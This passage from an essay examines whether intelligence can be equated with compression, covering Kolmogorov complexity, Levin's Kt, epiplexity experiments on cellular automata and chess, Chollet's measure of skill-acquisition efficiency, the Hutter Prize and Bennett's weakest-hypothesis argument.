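Qin and Zhang propose a compression scheme in which usefulness counts directly. The receiver doesn't have to recover one exact text, as in ordinary compression, but can accept any output that passes an agreed test. If the system often produces acceptable outputs, the sender only has to transmit the number of a random seed that leads to one.

By this standard, the tuned model in the example compresses better. If only the second answer passes the test, specifying it takes 1.74 bits with p and 0.47 bits with q*. Qin and Zhang's experiments varied what surrounds a model rather than comparing base models with tuned ones, but they show similar gains. Giving a model relevant documents cut the average code length of a correct answer from 24.5 to 6.2 bits. In another experiment, a system designed protein sequences that had to satisfy a checker. Letting the system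 read why the checker had rejected a sequence raised its success rate from 68% to 98% and cut the average code length from 403 to 28 bits.

This restores the link between usefulness and short codes, but the test now has the role that the reward had before. With a different test, the same system could get a very different score. Qin and Zhang accept this, and hold that any such score is relative to the task, the test, the tools and the computing budget. When the sender had 64 attempts at summarising a story instead of one, the average code length fell from 292 to 128 bits. Such a score may well be useful to engineers, but it doesn't establish that compressing a text is the same as being intelligent.

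### Does reward training add ability?

A defender can argue that all this matters little if post-training only draws out abilities that pretraining created. Huang and colleagues call this the common belief and give it as another reason for testing only base models. Since then, training models with rewards on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers has greatly improved results, and researchers disagree about where the improvement comes from.

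*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) finds that reward-trained models use lines of reasoning that their base models can already produce, and that the training often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem in 10% of attempts and a hard one in 1%, and reward training changes these figures to 90% and 0%. With one attempt at each problem, the tuned model does much better. With 500 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the tuned model will solve only the easy one.

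*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that reward training made models increasingly produce answers that were already likely under the base model. Performance improved on problems that the base model often solved and fell on those it rarely solved.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reward training can take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base if it follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems. The formula for q* shows how both sides could be right. It gives zero probability to any text that has zero probability under the base model, but language models give almost no text a probability of exactly zero. If each round of training starts from the result of the last, with exp(1/β) = 6 as before, the odds of a rewarded answer grow sixfold with each round. An answer that began with a probability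 of one in a million would reach 98% after ten rounds.

The training would probably never start, because a model has to produce an answer before it can be rewarded for it. Training on a suitable sequence of easier problems could make the necessary steps more likely, until the model produced the full answer. It would be odd to say that training had merely drawn this ability out of the base model, since nobody could have got the answer from that model in a reasonable number of attempts. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without any human games.

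The evidence from 2025 seems good for the methods it covers, but it doesn't establish a limit on reward training in general. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* concludes that current methods have not realised the potential of reinforcement learning, and finds that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, can add new patterns of reasoning. Even when the base model could already solve a problem, a solution that appears once in a hundred attempts is useful only to someone who can tell it from the other ninety-nine. Reward training puts the results of that checking into the model, and the base model's log loss doesn't measure them.

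## Can a measure that ignores computing time be a measure of intelligence?

If a model finds the right solution once in a hundred attempts, finding it takes about a hundred times the computation of a single attempt. Kolmogorov complexity ignores the amount of computation, so a program that finishes in a second scores the same as an equally long one that needs a trillion years. Critics object that such a measure treats a problem as trivial whenever a short program would eventually solve it. For example, a program for perfect chess needs little more than the rules and an instruction to search every line of play to its end, but no computer could finish the search needed to choose the first move.

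The Hutter Prize FAQ gives a more extreme example. If the universe follows computable laws from a simple starting state, a program could simulate all of it, locate the prize's gigabyte of Wikipedia inside the simulation and print it. Hutter thinks such a program might be only a few kilobytes long, while the record for real compressors is about 116 megabytes. He also points out that, with unlimited computing, running all programs side by side would approach the best possible compression. That procedure is a short program and contains no knowledge of language or the world. So without a time limit, a clever compressor could not do better.

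### A gigabyte from a 256-bit seed

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string of bits. It is secure if no feasible method can tell its output from coin tosses, which means that no feasible method can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. A method is feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Secure generators exist if one-way functions do.

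Suppose the generator takes 4,000 bits to write down. Someone tosses a coin 256 times to choose a seed and then generates a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits. The generator and seed together are enough to print the file, so its Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 4,256 bits. Solomonoff induction would make some early mistakes and then predict the remaining billions of bits almost perfectly. A feasible predictor can do no better than chance, and its code length is about 8 billion bits. Finding the seed by brute force would mean trying up to 2^256 (about 10^77) seeds. At a billion billion seeds per second, that would take around 4 × 10^51 years.

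A defender can answer that the ideal only sets an upper limit, and that a system able to crack the generator would be more capable than any we have. Both points are true, but the limit doesn't help rank actual systems, because a coin, gzip and the world's best cryptographer all fall short of it by the same 8 billion bits on this file.

### The puzzle of AlphaZero's weights

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, raise a related puzzle about where the information in AlphaZero's trained network came from. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is a short program, yet the trained network has tens of millions of parameters.

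On the classical account, there is hardly any to explain. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a constant. The weights therefore contain little more information than the rules, the training program and any random seed. Shannon's theory has a similar result, the data processing inequality, by which no amount of processing can make data more informative about something else.

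Both results are correct, but they leave out computing time, which matters to anyone who wants to play chess. Someone with the weights could start playing at once, while someone with only the training program would first have to run it for thousands of hours on specialised chips. The same problem arises in mathematics. By these measures, a proof that took centuries to find adds almost nothing to the axioms and the statement of the theorem, because a short program could find it by trying every possible proof in order.

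### Adding the running time

*Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) says that plain Kolmogorov complexity tends to be unsuitable where running time matters, as in cryptography and learning theory. In 1984 the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced a measure that includes it:

Kt(x) = min_q [ℓ(q) + log2 t(q, x)].

Here ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits, and t(q, x) is the number of steps it takes to print x.

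The logarithm makes sense in terms of a search procedure that Filan, Hutter and Leike describe in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016). In phase i, the procedure runs every program q of up to i bits for 2^(i−ℓ(q)) steps. A 10-bit program that needs 64 steps finishes in phase 16, because 2^(16−10) = 64, and its ℓ(q) + log2 t is also 16. The first 16 phases take about two million steps in total. Kt is therefore roughly the logarithm of the time that a brute-force search would need. Levin introduced Kt in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984), where he states that searching candidates in order of increasing Kt is, up to a constant factor, the fastest way to solve any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The constant factor can be astronomically large.

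Hutter has calculated how Kt would affect his prize if it were used for scoring. Kt adds a penalty of one bit each time a program's running time doubles. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, or roughly 2^21, so the penalty for a program that ran for 30 days would be only about 21 bits larger than for one that ran for a second. That is less than three bytes, in a contest where entries are over 100 megabytes long. Even 10^100 steps would add only 332 bits. Hutter concludes that a practical penalty would have to be much stronger.

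Kt hardly changes the result for the pseudorandom file either. If the generator needs 100 billion steps to print the file, the logarithm adds 37 bits, which brings the total to about 4,293. Kt accounts for the time it takes to run a program but not the time it takes to find it, and this program runs very quickly for anyone who already has the seed.

Kt alone doesn't distinguish an enormous file that nobody can feasibly compress from a short string that anyone can store, even though it is roughly the logarithm of the time needed to find the program. For someone who knows the generator, the file has a Kt of about 293 bits, and a search of 2^293 steps is hopeless. But a string of 285 coin tosses has about the same Kt, and a compressor can handle it by copying it out.

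The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, applies the same idea to prediction. Like Solomonoff's mixture it gives short programs more weight, but it also favours fast ones. Filan and his co-authors study a variant based directly on Kt:

S_Kt(x) = Σ_q 2^−ℓ(q) / t(q, x),

where the sum is over all programs that print x. Up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's version has 2^−2ℓ(q) in place of 2^−ℓ(q). Filan and colleagues prove that on any sequence that some program generates in polynomial time, the number of wrong predictions from either prior grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. By their bound, the Kt version would get fewer than 6,000 of the file's 8 billion bits wrong.

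This doesn't contradict the security of the generator, because nobody could compute the predictions in time. Filan and colleagues prove that neither prior is computable in polynomial time. If one were, a fast program could compute its prediction at each step and output the opposite bit. The prior would then be wrong every time on a sequence that a fast program generates, although it is supposed to make only a few errors on such sequences. More generally, a predictor that succeeds on every sequence of a certain computational difficulty must be harder to compute than those sequences, which is also why Solomonoff's mixture is uncomputable. No feasible predictor can therefore be universal, even among feasible sequences.

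### Depth and usable information

Charles Bennett's logical depth, from 1988, is the number of steps a nearly shortest program needs to print a string, so it measures time instead of length. A string of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A record of coin tosses is shallow too, since the shortest program for it copies it out. AlphaZero's weights are probably deep, because the short program that produces them has to play millions of games.

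Depth gives a sensible answer to the AlphaZero puzzle, which is that the weights are valuable because they store the results of a long computation. *On the polynomial depth of various sets of random strings* (2010) gives another example, in which a string that is random by Levin's measure is shallow, but a list of which strings are random in this sense is deep and contains useful information. But a long computation need not produce anything useful. If someone encrypted a gigabyte of zeros a trillion times over, the result would presumably be deep, but a reader without the key could learn nothing from it. The pseudorandom file is quick to print, so it counts as fairly shallow. That is reasonable for something without useful structure, but it doesn't show that the file is unpredictable.

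Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start instead from what a particular observer can predict. Let V be the set of predictors available to the observer. The observer's uncertainty about Y after seeing X is the lowest average code length that any predictor in V achieves:

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[−log2 f(Y|X)].

The usable information in X about Y is the reduction in this uncertainty, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X). (Strictly, the minimum is a greatest lower bound.)

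Suppose an army is equally likely to attack at dawn or at dusk, and an intercepted message gives the time. If the message is readable, it removes one bit of uncertainty, so it contains one bit of usable information. If it is securely encrypted and V contains only feasible predictors, the best available forecast is still 50–50, so the message contains no usable information. Decrypting it raises the usable information to one bit. Computation can therefore create usable information, which the data processing inequality rules out for Shannon information. If V contains every possible predictor, the two quantities are equal.

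This measure handles the pseudorandom file correctly, because when the seed is fresh, the first half of the file gives a feasible observer practically no usable information about the second. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single examples, which can be negative, meaning that the predictor would have done better to ignore the input. But these measures only quantify how well an observer can predict. A predictor of coin tosses and a predictor of chess games might need the same number of bits per symbol, even though only the chess predictor has learned anything.

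### Separating structure from noise

Finzi and colleagues' epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, is meant to capture what there is to learn. They apply MDL, but consider only programs P that can calculate probabilities and generate samples within a time limit T. Among these they choose the P* that minimises

ℓ(P) + E[log2(1/P(X))].

The first term for P*, its length, is the epiplexity of X. The second term, the average number of bits needed to encode the data with P*, is the time-bounded entropy. Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, and an alternating string of zeros and ones has very little of either. The table applies several measures to the earlier file and, for comparison, to a file of real coin tosses.

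| Measure | A gigabyte of coin tosses | A gigabyte from a random 256-bit seed |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | about 8 billion bits | at most about 4,256 bits |
| Levin's Kt | about 8 billion bits | at most about 4,293 bits |
| Time-bounded entropy | about 8 billion bits | about 8 billion bits |
| Epiplexity | close to zero | close to zero |

Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy treat the two files alike, as an observer with a feasible amount of computing time would have to. Kt does not, because it lets one choose the program after seeing the file, so the program can contain the seed. Finzi and colleagues' definition requires a single predictor, chosen in advance, for all the files that the generator might produce.

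If X is a single fixed file, the old problem returns. A predictor with the right seed built in runs quickly and gives the file a probability of 1, and the definition doesn't count the time spent finding the seed. Finzi and colleagues criticise usable information for limiting the time to run a predictor but not the time to find it. Their own formal definition seems open to the same criticism when applied to a single file.

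Their practical estimates do better, because they use neural networks and count most of the computing used in training. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and using it on a test set of M tokens takes another 2NM. The total has to fit within the budget.

The simpler of their two estimates comes from the loss curve, which plots the loss during training. The sequential code length is the sum of the losses on each item, measured before the network trains on that item. Subtracting the trained network's code length for the same items leaves the area between the curve and its final level. If the loss on five successive items is 8, 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, the estimate is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 bits. Noise and very simple data both give low estimates, because the loss never falls on noise and falls almost at once on very simple data.

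This method isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. A more careful method trains a student network on text generated by a teacher network and adds up the bits needed to specify that text to someone who already has the student. It usually gives an estimate several times smaller and takes 2 to 10 times as long, but the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

### What the experiments found

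Finzi and colleagues' clearest demonstration uses cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. The researchers trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Rule 15 produces simple patterns, which the networks soon learned to predict, so both entropy and epiplexity were low. Under rule 30 the networks made no progress, so entropy was at its maximum and there was no epiplexity. Under rule 54 the loss fell slowly, which gave moderate entropy and high epiplexity. The three rules are almost equally short, so Kolmogorov complexity would hardly distinguish their outputs.

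In another experiment, a network had to predict the result of four updates under rule 30 while up to five of the 32 starting cells were hidden from it. Its loss settled at the lowest possible value, one bit per hidden cell. The computing it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, which is consistent with testing every possibility. Estimated epiplexity also grew. The program that made the data only ran the rule forwards, but a good predictor also had to reason backwards from the result. So a time-limited predictor can learn something that was not part of the process that generated its data.

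More computing can also reduce the structure a predictor needs. Networks that predicted 64 updates of rule 54 at once had to learn how the larger patterns move and collide, and their epiplexity rose with the amount of computing allowed. Beyond a certain amount, networks that worked through the intermediate states gave the shorter total description, and epiplexity dropped sharply. These networks had apparently learned the short rule and had enough computing to apply it repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero is similar, because the best way to play chess with a moderate amount of computing is a network with millions of parameters, while with an astronomical amount it is a short program that searches every possibility. This seems a good answer to the puzzle, although it is an argument by analogy and not a measurement of AlphaZero's network.

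The chess experiment is the most awkward for anyone who equates intelligence with compression, because the networks that compressed their training data less well learned more that was useful on other tasks. One set of networks read the moves of each game followed by the final position, and another read the final position followed by the moves. The two formats contain the same information in Shannon's sense, but the second was harder to predict, and had higher entropy and higher epiplexity at larger budgets. After further training on 50,000 examples, the networks that had read the position first did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

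Natural datasets also differ widely in epiplexity. With five billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images, the images contained the most total information but the least epiplexity, because over 99% of their information was unpredictable detail. Text had the most epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues also derive a formula for a dataset's epiplexity when computing is plentiful. With their published constants, a trillion tokens of text would contain about 90 billion bits of learnable structure, or 3% of its information, and a trillion tokens of 32-by-32-pixel images about 5 billion bits, or 0.2%. These figures rely on the loss-curve method, so they are probably too high, but the gap between text and images fits the observation that training on text carries over to other tasks better than training on images.

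Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular task, since the structure may be irrelevant to it. They also prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, but this proven rate is far slower than the growth they estimate for natural data.

### Does a time limit rescue the thesis?

Hutter replies briefly to the objection in the prize's FAQ. He mentions the view that the notion of intelligence should include time and memory, and says that AI systems will face limits on resources in any case. The prize limits the time for compressing as well as for decompressing, so an entrant can't spend years searching for the ideal archive and submit only the result. This is a good defence of the prize, and it also helps the claim that compression is a measure of intelligence. Evidence for that claim,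 such as the correlation Huang and colleagues found between compression and benchmark scores, came from real models with finite computing resources and didn't depend on Kolmogorov complexity.

The claim that compression and intelligence are identical is harder to defend, because a bounded theory needs an exchange rate between bits and time. Suppose one program compresses Wikipedia to 110 megabytes in 30 days and another compresses it to 116 megabytes in a second. The slow program scores better on Kt because it saves 48 million bits, while its extra running time adds only 21. A person who needs an answer today would prefer the fast one. A hard time limit avoids the exchange rate, but then someone has to choose the limit, and the cellular automaton experiment shows that the best kind of predictor can change with it. Chollet lists energy and risk among the other factors that could count. The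 theorem about codes and probabilities doesn't determine how to weigh any of them, and a reasonable choice depends on what the system is for.

Epiplexity also depends on the observer. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the measure to markets and notes that the epiplexity of simulated prices can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code. Epiplexity is a property of data for a given observer, so a high value doesn't mean the observer is intelligent.

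A defender can still say that intelligence is finding the shortest description that can be found and used in the computing time available. This is a better theory than the original and may well be right about much of learning. But accepting it means giving up the idea that a shorter description always shows more understanding. A program that searches every line of play describes perfect chess far more briefly than any trained network describes good chess, but it is too slow to use in a timed game. Under a time limit, it is often better to store more in order to compute less. The extreme case is a lookup table, which stores every answer in advance, so the time-limited theory also has to rule out descriptions that are fast only because they are enormous.

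## Is intelligence the efficiency of learning rather than the shortness of a description?

A complete lookup table for chess would play perfectly without having learned anything. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) separates intelligence from performance because of cases like this. He argues that developers can give a program as much skill at a task as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. He treats skill as a property of the finished program and intelligence as a property of the process that produced it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have been good at learning, but we can't infer this about a machine that plays well.

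Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks. Schematically, each task contributes the expected value of

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are the relevant information a system has before training, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. The full formula also weights tasks by how much one values skill at them. Suppose two systems both start with priors of 0.2 and reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5. If the first needs 0.1 of experience and the second needs 0.7, the first scores 1.5 and the second scores 0.5. The chess networks that learned from 15.3 billion of Stockfish's estimates would presumably score low, even though they play chess well.

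Generalization difficulty measures how much the evaluation demands beyond the training. Let T be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, and E the shortest program that does well enough in the evaluation. Then

difficulty = H(E | T) / H(E),

where H is Kolmogorov complexity and H(E | T) is the length of the shortest program that outputs E when given T. If E takes 1,000 bits from scratch but only 250 bits for someone who already has T, the difficulty is 0.25. (Chollet's text describes the ratio as the share of E that T explains, but the formula gives the share that T leaves unexplained.) If T already passes the evaluation, the difficulty is zero.

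Chollet criticizes compression but relies on Kolmogorov complexity, as its defenders do, so his definition inherits the problems of that mathematics. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), the logician Yuri Gurevich points out that a change of reference machine can add a constant to every length. If it adds a million bits to both terms of Chollet's ratio, a difficulty of 1/100 becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. Gurevich finds the formalism unconvincing and notes that Chollet proves no theorems with it. He accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that it is the whole of it. Chollet himself presents his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the "one true" definition. His objection to compression therefore depends on the argument behind the formula.

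### The case against compressing the past

Chollet argues that the shortest program that fits the training examples won't necessarily generalise best, even though Occam's razor suggests it should. The shortest program leaves out everything the examples didn't require, and some of that may matter later. Preparing for an uncertain future takes extra space, which makes it "antagonistic to policy compression".

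He illustrates this with points on a line, where −0.75 is labelled False and 0.15 is labelled True. One of the shortest rules that fits both is "x > 0", but it mislabels a third point, −0.1, whose label is True. A nearest-neighbour program stores the first two points and copies the label of whichever is closer. It takes up more space than the rule, but it labels −0.1 correctly, because −0.1 is 0.25 away from the True point and 0.65 away from the False one.

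The example shows that the shortest rule can fail, but it gives no reason to think that longer rules usually do better. With only two stored points, the nearest-neighbour program gives the same answers as the rule "x > −0.3", because −0.3 is halfway between them. If the third point had been False, "x > 0" would have been right and the nearest-neighbour program wrong.

In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, François Chollet said that he used to believe cognition is compression but now regards compression as one of its tools. He asked listeners to imagine a ten-year-old child and the shortest program that would have produced the best possible behaviour over those ten years, given the child's rewards and punishments. He argued that this program would be useless for the next seventy years, whereas real children play, explore and pick up things that have no use yet. Chollet made the same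 point about investing. Compressing twenty years of stock prices into the best trading strategy produces a strategy of buying Apple and later perhaps Tesla, but a sensible investor holds a balanced portfolio because the past winners may not win again.

Part of this conclusion is built into Chollet's definitions. He defines difficulty as the distance from the shortest training solution, so every task on which that solution succeeds has a difficulty of zero and adds nothing to the score. A system that always picks the shortest program therefore gets no credit for generalising, however often it does so. How often it generalises is an empirical question, and Chollet has conceded a good deal on it. In a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he said that choosing the shortest program "absolutely leads to generalization".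 He also said that language models generalise to some degree because their limited number of parameters forces them to build new programs out of pieces of old ones. But he held that this is enough only in a static world, where future situations resemble past ones, and that intelligence is needed for everything else.

### Behaviour and observations

The program in the story of the ten-year-old compresses the behaviour that would have earned the most reward, but Hutter's thesis is about compressing everything the child observes. Suppose the neighbours speak Portuguese all day, and nobody ever rewards the child for understanding them. The shortest program for collecting rewards would include no Portuguese. A program that has to encode everything the child hears can save bits on every conversation by learning some Portuguese, and that knowledge will be available if the family later moves to Lisbon.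 Similarly, the trading strategy "Buy Apple" is short because it leaves out the price history, whereas a lossless archive of the market would contain the price of every stock on every day.

Hutter gives a closely related reason for requiring lossless compression in his prize. According to the FAQ of the Human Knowledge Compression Contest, storing what looks like noise today does no harm and "allows future reconsideration". Chollet asks for almost the same thing when he says that generalisation requires keeping past data that seemed useless at the time. A lossless archive still contains both labelled points, so a learner can always go back and fit a new rule.

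Chollet's argument therefore seems right about compressing a policy and wrong about lossless compression of observations. It may still apply to many practical systems, because a trained network keeps mainly what helped it during training and usually has no archive of its past observations. The risk of losing useful information should be greatest when training consisted only of rewards for behaviour, since the network can then lose anything that never affected a reward.

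### Keeping more than one hypothesis

Even a learner with a perfect memory has to decide which rule to use. MDL picks a single model, but Solomonoff induction keeps every program that fits the data. For example, suppose the only candidates for the labelled points are the nine rules "x > t", with t running from −0.7 to 0.1 in steps of 0.1. All nine fit the two training points. If "x > 0" is three bits shorter than each of the others, it has eight times the weight of each. It therefore has half of the total weight, and the other eight share the rest.

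Six of the nine rules label −0.1 as True, so the mixture gives True a probability of 6/16. The mixture favors False, which is wrong, but encoding the correct label takes only 1.4 bits, and afterwards all the weight is on the six rules that predicted it. A learner that had committed to "x > 0" would have given the correct label a probability of zero.

*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes a starker conflict between committing to one hypothesis and hedging. Given a long run of zeros, MDL selects the hypothesis that the source always produces zeros, while Bayes's rule with a suitable prior selects a fair coin, which could have produced the run. Suppose a mixture starts with equal weights on these two hypotheses. After ten zeros, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of "always zero". If a one then appears, encoding it takes about 11 bits, and the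 mixture puts all its weight on the fair coin. A learner that had kept only "always zero" could not encode the one.

The balanced portfolio works in the same way. An investor who splits some money equally among eight stocks and leaves it there will end up with at least an eighth of what they would have had by putting it all in the best one. Likewise, a mixture that gives eight programs equal weight will end up at most three bits behind the best of them. So Chollet's own example of good sense is close to Solomonoff induction, the theory he meant to reject. However, a mixture protects against a change only if at least one of its programs anticipates the change or can adapt to it. Solomonoff's mixture contains every computable pattern of change, but a real system's hypotheses cover far fewer.

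### Slow learning costs bits

Sequential code length addresses Chollet's objection more directly, because slow learning makes the code longer. The table shows how many bits two imaginary learners need to encode each of eight items.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| Slow learner | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 36 |

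Both learners end up needing one bit per item, so they would score the same on a test of final skill. But the quick learner's code is 17 bits shorter. The loss-curve estimate that Finzi and colleagues use for epiplexity gives 11 bits for the quick learner and 28 for the slow one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats this quantity as the description length of the learned model. By this measure, learning from less data is the same as finding a shorter description.

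Experiments also support the connection. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) point out in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that training a network to predict the next item in many small datasets minimises sequential code length, and so trains it to learn quickly from the examples it is given. They compared such a network with a control trained only to reproduce examples it had already seen. The tasks included fitting curves and a version of the game Mastermind, in which the network must infer a hidden eight-digit code from feedback on random guesses. With many examples, the two networks did equally well. With few examples, the control did worse, and in the curve-fitting tests it tended to fit needlessly complicated curves to the noise.

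Hutter's prize also penalizes prior knowledge, because it counts the size of the program. A 1,000-bit program that needs 300 bits for the data has the same total as a 1,200-bit program that needs 100, so building in 200 bits of knowledge brings no advantage if it saves only 200 bits on the data. The program's size and the bits needed for the data correspond roughly to priors and experience in Chollet's formula, although Chollet counts only the information relevant to a task, while Hutter counts every byte of the program.

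However, the result can depend on how much data there is. Suppose one learner needs 5 bits for the first item and 3 for every later one, while a second needs 8, 6, 4 and 2 bits for the first four items and 1 bit for each item after that. After four items, the first learner has needed fewer bits, 14 against 20. The totals are equal at 23 after seven items, and after ten the second learner's total is lower, at 26 against 32. Elmoznino and colleagues found a similar reversal in Mastermind. A network that learned from examples in its context did better when there were few of them, and a network trained from scratch on the examples did better when there were many, though it could also use far more computing time. Chollet's formula has the same difficulty because it counts the experience needed to reach a chosen level of skill, and a low level would favour the first learner while a high level would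 favour the second.

### What a single file can test

Hutter claims in his FAQ that sequential compression "subsumes" few-shot learning, continual learning and several other kinds, because an ideal compressor finds every regularity in the data and so will match any specialised learner to the extent that the learner is effective. This seems right in principle, and the quick learner above shows how it works. But few-shot learning helps compress a file only if the file contains unfamiliar tasks, and these will make up a small part of most files.

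A sum of bits gives equal weight to every bit saved, whether on a familiar phrase or a new idea. Suppose a file consists of a million routine items and a hundred that require some new skill. A system that saves 10 bits on each novel item saves 1,000 bits in total, while one that saves a hundredth of a bit on each routine item saves 10,000. The second system compresses the file better, but its savings would not count on Chollet's measure if the routine items involve no generalisation. The defence based on sequential code length does not answer this part of his objection.

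Elmoznino and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of Mastermind and a number of examples, then measured how well it predicted the next answer. It did much worse than a small network trained on the game, and worse even than a baseline that used only how often each answer had appeared. GPT-4 is now an old model and this was a single game, so we can't infer from this result what language models can do today. But it shows that a system can predict ordinary text very well and still need a long code for an unfamiliar task.

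The essay *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* makes the related complaint that predicting the prize's fixed encyclopedia text mostly tests how well a program captures local regularities. Contestants can also choose learning methods that suit this file. Hutter accepts that the best compressors may be somewhat tuned to the file, but he expects the main progress to come from programs that learn the rules of language from the data, since these would compress other texts well too. This is reasonable, but the contest doesn't test it.

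The essay proposes to freeze each system and score it on the changes people later make to Wikipedia. A good system would have to predict which facts will go out of date and which articles will grow. One reason Hutter avoids separate test sets is that the test material may have leaked into the training data, but these changes would be written after the system was frozen. Each entrant would also receive the predictions of the best existing system and earn credit only for the bits it saved beyond them, so a larger model that only reproduced those predictions would earn no credit.

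Testing on future text would bring the prize closer to what Chollet wants, a test of situations the system's developers did not foresee, but it would still score systems by code length. The fixed-corpus complaint is therefore a good objection to using one familiar file, but not to measuring intelligence by compression. Even with future text, most changes will probably be routine, and somebody will have to decide how much the surprising ones should count.

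### Short hypotheses and weak ones

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, argues in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023) that a learner should choose the weakest hypothesis that fits the data, meaning the one that permits the most outcomes. His principle is that explanations should be no more specific than necessary. The statement "All things are blue crabs" is short but very strong, because it rules out nearly everything.

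In his formal example there are six possible outcomes, each described by a set of basic facts. Three can occur in situations the learner has seen, and two of these are correct. The hypothesis "z" consists of a single fact and permits only the two correct outcomes. The hypothesis "j and k" is longer, but it permits the two correct outcomes and two more that belong to situations the learner hasn't met. A learner that prefers the shortest hypothesis would choose "z", while one that prefers the weakest would choose "j and k".

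Bennett offers a proof that choosing the weakest hypothesis gives the best chance of generalising if all tasks are equally likely. The proof counts every set of further outcomes that a hypothesis permits, so each extra outcome doubles the count. But by Bennett's definition, a hypothesis succeeds only if it permits all the correct outcomes and none of the incorrect ones. One of the new situations in his example has two possible outcomes, of which the hypothesis "j and k" permits one and the hypothesis "z" permits neither. There are four possible sets of correct outcomes, including the empty set, and each hypothesis matches exactly one. If all four sets are equally likely, weakness gives no advantage. Weakness does help if some outcome has to be correct, because "z" then always fails. The assumption that all tasks are equally likely is also doubtful, since the world is much more regular than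 this assumption implies.

Bennett's experiments are better evidence. A program was given some of the 16 possible sums or products of two small binary numbers and had to restore a missing digit in all 16. The table shows how often it got all 16 right when it chose the weakest hypothesis and when it chose the shortest.

| Task | Examples seen | Weakest hypothesis | Shortest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
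| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

Bennett's later papers describe this as an improvement of 110–500%, but the original figures are ratios. The weakest hypothesis generalised between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest, and the fivefold difference comes from comparing 5% with 1%. With 14 examples, the advantage is large and well outside the margins of error. The problems are tiny, though, and "shortest" means the fewest terms in a logical formula written in one particular vocabulary. A learner whose language already included addition could describe all 16 sums very briefly.

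*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) takes up this dependence on vocabulary. It shows that if a language had a separate word for every possible rule, every rule would be one word long, and length would not help in choosing between them. Real vocabularies are finite, and Bennett argues that natural selection, or any other process that favours versatile systems, will tend to produce vocabularies in which widely applicable rules are short. Shortness would then correlate with good generalisation without causing it. This is a plausible explanation of why compression works as well as it does, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim that intelligence simply is compression, because much of the work would be acquiring a language in which the useful rules are short.

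In the survey *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) says that a system can pursue both shortness and weakness. He also says that Chollet's measure, like Legg and Hutter's, equates simplicity with generality. This second claim is hard to reconcile with the labelled points, which Chollet uses to show that the simplest rule may fail to generalise. Chollet uses program length as a unit of measurement, not as a sign that a program will generalise.

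The labelled points also show that code length penalises a learner for vagueness as well as overconfidence, whereas Bennett's preference for weak hypotheses by itself guards only against claiming too much. A very weak hypothesis would give False at −0.75 and below, True at 0.15 and above, and allow either label in between. The third point can't contradict this hypothesis, but the hypothesis doesn't help to predict that point's label either, so encoding the label takes a full bit. A learner with good reason to expect True could give it a probability of 90%. It would then need only 0.15 bits if the label was True, but 3.3 bits if it was False.

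## Can searching for short descriptions solve tests of learning from few examples?

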